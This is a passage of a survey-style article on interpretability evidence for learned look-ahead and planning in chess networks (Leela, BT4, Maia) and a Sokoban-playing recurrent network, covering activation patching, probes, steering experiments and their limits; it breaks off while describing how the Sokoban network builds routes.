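In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, Black's king stands in the corner on h8 (the letter is the column and the number is the row), behind a pawn on h7. White has a rook on d4 and a knight that can jump to g6. The knight move is check, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. The capture clears the column in front of the king, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. White has no other way to win. Jenner and colleagues count every turn by either side as a move, so the knight's jump is the first move, the capture the second and the rook's mate the third.

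Leela may choose the knight move because the rook will then give mate, and not just because the arrangement of pieces is familiar. If so, its choice should depend on information held at the square h4, even though the knight never goes near that square.

### Looking for the rook's move

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed the many that were easy enough to solve by recognizing patterns. To find these, they ran a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, and dropped every puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's correct moves. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves, because there is no reason to expect a network that misses the solution to represent it. Finally, they required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that they had one definite third move to look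 for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

Activation patching needs a second position to take activity from. The researchers generated a few hundred small changes to each board, such as an added pawn, and kept one that made Leela rate the solution poorly but hardly affected the weak network's output. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so any piece there blocks the rook's check. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activity on one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered board.

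They measured the damage in log odds. If the network gives the correct move a probability *p* before patching and *p*′ afterwards, the loss is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers excluded the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, then patched whichever of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds most in each puzzle. The average drop was only 0.55, which takes 50% down to 37%.

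In the early layers, the square that matters most is h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, and in the late layers it is g6, where the network reads off the score for the knight move. So something must carry information from h4 to g6.

Jenner and colleagues traced part of this flow to a single attention head, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12). Patching it did more damage on average than patching any other head. A head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which sets how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one for the flow from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. This did far more damage than setting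 all the other 4,095 weights to zero at once.

Other heads connect squares in the way a particular piece moves. The researchers found 29 rook heads, 27 bishop heads and 22 knight heads among the network's 360. If the network works out what a piece could do from its future square, the heads for that piece should matter. To test this, they took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked information from its target square, except to the square the piece came from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with solutions longer than three moves. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

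The researchers also trained a probe to name the third move's target square. Given the target of the first move, the probe assigns a probability to every square *y*:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the targets of the first and third moves, and *h* is the network's activity on a square. Training the probe sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares the activity on g6 with the activity on each square and should pick h4. Using activity from after layer 12, the probe was right on 92% of puzzles outside its training set. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights were right on only 15%.

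The probe and the interventions are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. They do not show that the network searches by comparing different lines, because every puzzle had one clearly best line. Jenner stressed this in a post about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A network could examine one promising line and fall back on a safe-looking move if that line fails, without comparing two lines.

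The effects also vary between puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, as in the knight puzzle. In the other selected puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 weights together. Jenner told Daniel Filan in an interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. Jenner also said that removing the direction the probe had found often hurt Leela's play, but so did other changes to the activity. The team had no result in which adding such a direction made Leela switch to a different line. Such a result would have been better evidence that the represented move determines Leela's choice.

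### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's target square also had a small effect. Leela therefore seems to look ahead about seven moves at most.

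How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the kind of position. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The third move's square mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the solver then played elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. It mattered least when the solver's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The head L12H12 was important mainly after sacrifices like the knight's, and more so when the line ended in checkmate. In longer puzzles without a mate, another head, L12H17, mattered more.

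This looks more like a set of specialized mechanisms than a single calculating procedure. However, the same grouping largely predicted how much the fifth move's square mattered, and L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves in some puzzles. A mechanism that works at several points in a line is more general than a memorized three-move pattern.

Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares lines. Among about 4 million puzzles, Cruz found 609 in which the network favored two first moves, each with a predictable reply and follow-up. Patching the target square of the follow-up in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line. This is expected if the probability of each first move depends on the moves that follow it. But the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so lowering the probability of one favored move tends to raise that of the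 other. The network could therefore be looking ahead along each line separately and combining the scores only at the output. The effects were also small, and Cruz gives results for groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Jenner described to Filan a similar but informal test on a few hand-made puzzles, each with two ways to start a mating sequence. Interfering with one way left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high. Interfering with both lowered the estimate by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as if either way was enough to keep the estimate high.

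The original look-ahead findings come from a smaller network than BT4, a more recent Leela network that solves 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026). *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks BT4's activity down into features, patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, such as the squares a rook defends. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice and rook mate, a cluster of features for a rook attack on h4 was active before either piece had moved, and other features carried this information to g6.

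Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 features that mattered most for BT4's top-ranked move with the 100 that mattered most for its second-ranked move. The overlap averaged about 7%, and less than 2% when the network was confident. Either separate look-aheads for different moves or separate patterns that each support their own move would produce this result.

Another of their positions is hard to reconcile with calculation. White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that seems to have nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Checking the queen move would have revealed the mate even with that pawn on the board. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of the mates in one that Lin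 and colleagues gave it.

### The case for pattern recognition

A commenter on Jenner's post, p.b., proposed a different explanation for the knight puzzle. In this account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the column in front of the king. Further training teaches it the exceptions, where the move fails because a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or because a black knight on g2 guards h4.

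A network like this also has to detect whether the rook can use h4, so interfering with the activity there would hurt its play too. This would still be look-ahead in a modest sense if the rook's move helps determine the knight's. p.b. doubts that the network has a general procedure it could apply to a combination unlike any in its training data.

Later in 2024, p.b. tested this with chess compositions, which are problems people invent rather than take from games. They usually have surprising solutions and look unlike the positions in Leela's training. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of a German chess-problem society, removed those with made-up rules, and checked the rest with Stockfish. That left 54,424, of which 1,895 had exactly one winning move. Most of these (1,274) were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

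The test relied on Leela's network estimating the chance of winning as well as choosing a move. If the network finds the first move by following the line to mate, it should also predict a win. If it only recognizes a promising type of move, its estimate can stay low.

The network solved slightly more than half of the puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved if the first move was right. It did better on deep mates than on shallow ones, the opposite of people and search programs. Its predicted chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% for those it missed. Even in solved puzzles, all of which were forced wins for White, the average estimate fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material.

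The depth result is weak evidence. As p.b. noted, composers of short problems have fewer later moves to make interesting, so they probably put more of the surprise into the first move. That alone could make short mates harder. Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend when they tested BT4 on mates from Lichess. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% for mates in one to 89.0% for mates in three and 70.7% for mates in five. This doesn't establish that BT4 calculates, either, because any particular long combination is likely to be rare in training and therefore harder to recognize.

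The low winning estimates are more of a problem for the look-ahead view. Jenner replied that many of the compositions were probably too hard for Leela, and that it may have found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural. That would explain the low estimates. Jenner's team had tried to avoid lucky solutions by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected people to object that it would select exactly the puzzles transformers are bad at.

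Jenner's reply is consistent with the results, but it also means that Leela can find the right first move in many difficult puzzles without identifying why it works. A fairer test would measure Leela's estimated chance of winning on the 22,500 filtered puzzles. If Leela predicts a win in most of them, the problem was with the composed puzzles.

Jenner and p.b. disagreed less about Leela than their conclusions suggest. p.b. thought the results ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's skill, but accepted that the network might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and objected mainly to the words "ruled out" because the puzzles were so unusual.

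They disagreed more about whether there is any boundary between the two mechanisms. Jenner described a spectrum. At one end, a network has learned that the knight move works with the pieces on exactly these squares. With slightly more general knowledge, it also handles the mirror image. It might then learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned because moving it would expose the king, so g6 is not really protected against any white piece. Further along, the same mechanism might cover all rook mates, then other mates, then attacks on the queen. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because it uses the same attention heads in many different positions.

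p.b. accepted that the cases shade into one another but expected a turning point. A pattern recognizer improves by storing more and more knowledge, whereas a search procedure needs much less of it. At some stage of training, a network on its way to search should therefore start replacing stored knowledge with a general algorithm. Small networks do this on some toy tasks, an effect that researchers call grokking, but p.b. did not think it had happened in Leela.

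Jenner agreed that Leela was probably below any such turning point and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns, but saw no reason for a turning point to exist. Jenner's scale runs from a table with an entry for every position to an exhaustive search with no rules of thumb, and a network stores less as soon as it moves away from the table.

Experiments might not settle whether a chess network calculates or recognizes patterns. p.b. imagined removing one type of combination from the examples that teach a network to predict checkmate, while leaving it in the examples that teach it which moves to play. A network that looks ahead would still predict the mate because it would play through the line internally, but a pattern recognizer would not predict it. Jenner thought a network might well pass this test if the two predictions were simple readouts from the same layers. Passing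 would then be little evidence of whether the network had followed the line.

Mészáros and colleagues trained a chess network on data that excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. The network fully solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with these unfamiliar sets of pieces. If it needed to have seen almost the same position before, its success rate should have dropped more. But an extra queen may leave most of a familiar pattern intact, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow memorization than against pattern recognition in general.

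### How patching can mislead

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) shows how easily a plausible result from this kind of experiment can mislead without the right comparison. It examines the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, not Leela, and looks at absolute pins, in which a piece cannot legally move because that would expose its own king to check. A probe trained on the network's activity detected pins far better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network or on random labels. Pushing the activity along the direction the probe found changed the network's predicted chance of winning. These results make it plausible, but do not establish, that the network uses a representation of pins to choose its moves.

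Two control experiments undermined this conclusion. In the first, the researchers pushed the activity by the same amount along a placebo direction, which represented only that a king was in line with a rook, bishop or queen, whether or not there was a pin. This had a larger effect than the original push, although the two directions were almost unrelated. In the second, the network's recommended move rarely changed, even when the predicted chance of winning moved into a different range.

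A series of posts on another chess transformer, Maia-3, made a similar correction. Earlier causal experiments had suggested that one of its attention heads detects forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The final post, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, reports that more carefully designed probes contradicted this, and that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. L12H12 could also turn out to have a broader function. Its effects show that it carries important information from h4 to g6, but calling that information a future move is an interpretation.

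Jenner and colleagues guarded against some of these errors. They measured the probability of the correct move itself, and they compared patching h4 with patching the most damaging of 61 other squares, which makes it unlikely that Leela is simply sensitive to any interference. But patching h4 replaces everything the network stores there, including whether Black guards the square and whether the square is in line with the king. A control equivalent to the placebo would disturb those facts about the current board but leave any representation of the rook's move intact. Their experiments don't include one, and it would be hard to design because the same facts determine whether the rook's move works.

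### Ordinary positions

The experiments show that Leela's network looks ahead in selected hard positions, but they do not measure how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. The 2.5% of puzzles that passed the filter is not an estimate of that contribution, because the filter removed easy puzzles whether or not the network looked ahead in them, and puzzles involve far more forcing lines than most positions in a game. In the discussion under the post, Jenner gave an informal impression that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Jenner added that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game.

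A network may be looking ahead in an ordinary position even if experiments find no effect there. Jenner guessed in the interview with Filan that look-ahead always runs to some extent, because it is probably hard for a neural network to switch a mechanism off completely. In many positions, learned rules of thumb would already give the right move, so removing the look-ahead would change nothing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong, so look-ahead can also be present without deciding the move.

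## When a chess network finds the right move and plays another

Leela's network sometimes represents the winning line in a puzzle but plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues studied this in the network that Jenner and colleagues had used, again without tree search. The first version of their paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), reported that the correct move often ranks first partway through the network and then drops. A 2026 revision attributes much of this to a learned preference for cautious moves, which the researchers call a safety prior (unrelated to AI safety).

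### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's network outputs move probabilities only after its last layer. However, each layer adds to the activity it receives instead of replacing it, so the activity partway through is already in roughly the form that the output stage takes as input. The researchers can therefore use a technique called the logit lens to get move probabilities from an earlier layer. For layer 8, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps between layers, and pass the result to the output stage.

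Some versions of the logit lens train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final answer. Such decoders would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find, so they did not train any. Their readings show what the network would play if the later layers added nothing, though the network never acts on these intermediate preferences.

The researchers ran a tournament in which each player used the moves preferred by a different layer, with 400 games between each pair of players. The rating was 351 before the first layer, layer 0, and 993 after layer 5, but only 1117 after layer 11. The last three layers, 12 to 14, then raised it to 1356, 1670 and 2268. Layer 12, where this jump begins, contains the look-ahead head L12H12.

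The network's ranking of moves also changes late. In positions from computer games, the rankings from early and middle layers had little in common with the final ranking, and agreement rose sharply only around layer 12. In GPT-2, an early language model, agreement with the final ranking rose almost steadily from layer to layer.

### Forgotten puzzles

In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move is the top-ranked move after some earlier layer but not after the last. Sandmann and colleagues searched the Lichess puzzles for such cases, using filters like those in the original look-ahead experiments. A much weaker network had to give the correct first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela also had to give more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves were on the board, so it could finish every combination in the set even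 though it did not choose the first move.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Leela solved another 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the line. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

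In one example, Black can force checkmate by starting with a queen capture on f1. The capture has a probability of 88.3% after layer 12, 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output. The network's first choice is to retreat the queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind according to Stockfish. When the researchers played each move and ran the network on the resulting position, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

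Most cases are less dramatic. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the solution falls from 26.2% after layer 13 to 15.9% after the last layer. Four other Leela networks of different sizes also lost correct solutions between layers, so the effect is not unique to this network.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues had kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on puzzles where Leela found the right move but played another. Patching the target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited the test.

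L12H12 also played much the same role as in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting its link from the third move's target square to the first move's did more damage than cutting its other 4,095 links combined. In the example above, cutting that link reduced the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead still supported the right move, but not enough for the network to play it.

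In the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the moves in these puzzles may be harder to predict.

The network's estimates of its winning chances seem to be evidence against look-ahead. At the start of forgotten puzzles, it estimates the player's chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, even though the player has a winning move, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. The average for solved puzzles is well above the roughly 40% that Leela gave to composed mating problems it solved, which suggests that the unusual compositions partly caused the low estimates in that earlier test.

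A low estimate can also reflect what the network is likely to play. For a player who follows a fixed policy, the value of a position is the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the probability of each move:

$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

Here *s* is the present position, π(*m* | *s*) is the probability of move *m*, and *s*ₘ is the position after that move. All values are from the same player's side. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela gives the solution an average probability of 16.9% and estimates about a 76% chance of winning after that move, which contributes 12.8 percentage points to the total. The other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. A network should therefore give a low estimate if it represents the winning line but will probably play something else, and also if it does not represent the line at all, so the estimate cannot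 distinguish the two cases.

### The safe-play preference

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues compared the kinds of moves that different layers favor. They used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, which score features of a position such as king safety and threats. A layer's preference for one term *c* is the average change in that term over the moves the layer would choose:

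$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m)-c(s)]$$

Here π_ℓ(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move *m*. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 11.

In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that made threats and attacked the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This is weak evidence by itself, because later layers also play more strongly, and stronger moves may score better on measures of defense.

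The researchers therefore tested the preference by steering. For each term, they calculated the direction in the network's activity that would most increase the final preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions, and then pushed the activity along or against that direction. The best result came from making the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats by pushing after layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the strength of the push. Pushing along fifty random directions helped much less on average.

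With the same push fixed at its best strength, the network solved 519 more of the general puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside the general set. Because the researchers had chosen the push without using these puzzles, this is good evidence that weakening caution brings back many lost solutions.

This does not show that caution was the only obstacle. With the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Making the network less cautious may simply make it more likely to play forcing moves, which would help with most puzzles. In the forgotten set, 98.3% of solutions start with a capture, check or sacrifice.

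Sandmann and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguished forcing moves from others. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related terms recovered clearly more puzzles than this relationship predicted, while the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, recovered only slightly more. A general push towards forcing moves therefore probably explains some of the recovery, but not all.

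Pushing layer 2 towards attacks on the opponent's king worked nearly as well as the push after layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that the layer 2 push recovered, about three quarters of the gain for the correct move appeared only in the last layer. The early push therefore seems to work mainly by reducing how much the last layer suppresses the solution.

Lin and colleagues found that BT4 missed a mate in one because it gave too much weight to the defensive role of the white pawn on g2. This is independent evidence of a cautious bias, but it comes from a single position.

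### What training asked for

Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them. On average, it received 93.1% of the visits. They ran this test because the network learns to reproduce the proportion of visits that the search gives to each move, so a search that missed sacrifices would teach the network to miss them too.

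| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of search visits given to the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Solution ranks first after layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Layer 13 matches the search better than the last layer does | 77.5% | 7.3% |

If these positions had come up in training, they would have pushed the network towards the solution, but they probably never did. Training reduces the average error over the positions that do come up, and the network uses the same weights for all of them. A preference for cautious moves can therefore persist if it usually helps, even if it gives the wrong answer in a few unusual positions. The network did not generalize correctly to these puzzles, even though the training target was right.

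Tree search corrects most of these errors during play. With a budget of 8 positions, Leela's full program finds the first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it finds 99.1%. With a budget of 8, the search does better if it takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the last layer, solving 75.3% of the puzzles.

### Luck and shallow rules

A correct move can rank first in an early layer for poor reasons. The queen capture on f1 already leads after layer 0, with 45.7% of the probability. But four queen captures, including this one, together have 98%, and the other three lose. This looks like a simple preference for capturing with the queen that happens to include the right move. By layer 12 the other three have fallen to about 6% combined, so the preference for f1 is much more selective.

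A puzzle can count as forgotten even if the correct move ranked first at only one earlier layer, which makes lucky cases more likely. Only 3,781 of the 8,648 correct moves still ranked first after layer 13. The rest had already lost the lead before the last layer, and some of them may have led only because of a shallow rule.

Even after layer 13, the top-ranked move may not depend on look-ahead. The researchers tested this by cutting the link in L12H12 and reading the move after layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which the solution still ranked first at that point and patching had shown look-ahead. The cut removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in that head. When they also cut a similar link in another head, which Cruz had identified, the figure rose to 44.4%.

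The same double cut removed the solution from first place in 32.2% of all 3,781 puzzles, or about 1,200, which is 14% of the full set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Look-ahead may matter in more of them, because the information can travel by other routes, but the total of 8,648 is not a count of winning plans that the network worked out and then rejected.

Rankings can also obscure which move's score changed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, avoided rankings when tracing moves through Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players, because a move's rank also depends on how strongly the network suppresses other moves. In a forgotten puzzle, the last layer might lower the score of the sacrifice or raise the score of the quiet move. Either would change the network's choice, but only the first would suppress the solution.

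### The last layer in ordinary play

The last layer raises the tournament rating from 1670 to 2268, a gap at which the full network would score about 97% of the points against a player using layer 13's moves. The last layer improves results even on the difficult puzzles. Across the forgotten and solved sets together, it corrects about 5,500 wrong first moves and replaces 3,781 right ones with wrong ones.

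This does not measure the value of caution alone, because the last layer has other functions too. Sandmann and colleagues tested steering only on puzzles, so their results do not show whether a less cautious Leela would win more games. It might well win fewer, since most positions contain no winning sacrifice and an unsound one usually loses. The researchers also say they do not know exactly how the network implements the preference. Stockfish's terms are approximate and cover only one move ahead. All the causal tests used one network.

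Late changes also help in some language models. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports that weakening the last 15% of a model's layers exposed errors that those layers normally correct.

### A mechanism that does not decide

Finding a look-ahead mechanism therefore does not show that it determines the network's move. Planning, as defined at the start, requires the predicted consequences to decide the action. In the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead supports the solution, the network has much of what planning requires, but something else decides the move. A researcher who found only the look-ahead would wrongly expect the network to solve the puzzle. Judging by the move alone, they might conclude that it could not look ahead. The same problem affects attempts to measure how much planning contributes to behavior.

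Language models can also hold the correct answer internally and output a wrong one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined language models that give the wrong answer when counting repeated words or pieces of words. Probes could still read the correct count from the models' internal activity, although the wrong answer became fixed 85% to 93% of the way through the layers. Counting is not planning, but as in the chess case, a probe that found the right answer would have been a poor guide to the model's output.

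## How a Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone

Researchers understand planning more fully in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban than in Leela. They have read plans from the Sokoban network's activity, replaced them with different ones, and worked out from the weights much of how the network builds them. Leela's network learned to imitate a search program, but the Sokoban network learned only from reward, with no planner to copy.

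### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and has to push every box onto a target square. It moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent. This small level has one box and one target, with walls all around the grid:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | agent | | | |
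| 3 | | box | | |
| 2 | | | wall | wall |
| 1 | | | | target |

The target is below the box and to its right, so pushing right looks as good as pushing down. But two pushes to the right leave the box permanently stuck on d3, with walls to its right and below it. The solution is to push the box down twice, walk round to a1, and push it right twice.

Guez and colleagues generated levels with four boxes in an 8-by-8 area, where boxes can block one another. They trained the agent on 900,000 levels and tested it on others. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

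The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates these numbers by applying the same learned rule at every square, using the numbers on that square and its eight neighbors. Information therefore travels one square per update, except for a summary of the whole board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. It has about 1.3 million parameters, far fewer than Leela's network.

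This design has no built-in component for predicting what a move will do to the board. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels, while an agent with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%. However, a large network with no memory between moves solved 96%, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a network plans.

### Thinking time and pacing

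Guez and colleagues found better evidence by giving the agent up to ten extra thinking steps before its first move. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a simpler DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. A recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve with extra steps.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. They found that the gain came from the extra computation making the agent less greedy. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without it, which could block the rest of the level. More than 16 thinking steps reduced the gain slightly.

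The agent sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the same number of steps when it was about to start a cycle. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps.

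They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still fell, the agent stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence that training rewarded the delay and that most of the circling was not an accident.

Pacing could still be a habit. An agent that circles when its plan is unfinished will solve more levels, so training can reinforce circling even if the network never predicts that it will help. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 100% is perfect.) The network seems to have learned a habit of waiting, which gives another process time to finish.

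### Plans formed, evaluated and acted on

Bush and colleagues looked for that process in a DRC they had trained for 250 million steps. They wanted evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, the three things their definition of planning requires.

They guessed that the network would store a plan in pieces, with two directions for each square. Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either can also be "never." In the solution to the small level above, the push direction is down for b3 and b2, right for b1 and c1, and "never" for every other square.

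A probe with only 160 parameters could decode both concepts from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. Adding the numbers for neighboring squares hardly helped, so each square holds its own part of the plan. Together, the probe's predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

These routes grow over the first few ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several can grow at once. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more closely. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same stage of training as these representations appeared. This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and uses the extra time to improve them.

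The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. In one, the plan first follows an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one. In another, the network assigns a box to a different target. Plans also adapt when walls appear or disappear during a level, unlike the stored predictions in a successor representation. But selected examples do not show how often the network revises a plan, or whether it does so because it predicted a failure.

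To test whether plans determine actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added one arrow pointing along the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, both for these interventions and for random directions of similar size.

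| Route changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk | From probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's walk | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | From probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers inserted only the first arrow of the long route, and the network worked out the rest, so the arrow affected more than the next move. But the levels were handmade with two obvious routes, so closing one left the network little choice.

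Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, changing the planned push on a single square in difficult ordinary levels. The box went in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. The change tended to fail when the new push would trap the box, and when the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan. The stored push therefore strongly influences the action but doesn't fully determine it. Changing the agent's planned walking direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, probably because the walking mostly follows from the pushes.

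The probe for box pushes also helps explain the pacing. On hard levels, its F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar times outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

### How the network builds a route

Probes can show that a plan exists, but not how the network makes one. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of their DRC directly. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one value for every square of the board. They labeled 59 of the 96 channels path channels. Of these, 20 represent pushes of boxes, 10 represent the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions.

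A high value at square b3 in a "box down" channel means that when a box is on b3, the agent should push it down. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps these directions separate by using short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for about 10 to 50 steps ahead. After the first box has left the square, the second box's direction moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

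Planning begins when weights that process the board place arrows near boxes and targets. An arrow that starts at a box points in a direction the box could be pushed. An arrow near a target points toward it from a square where a push would bring a box closer.

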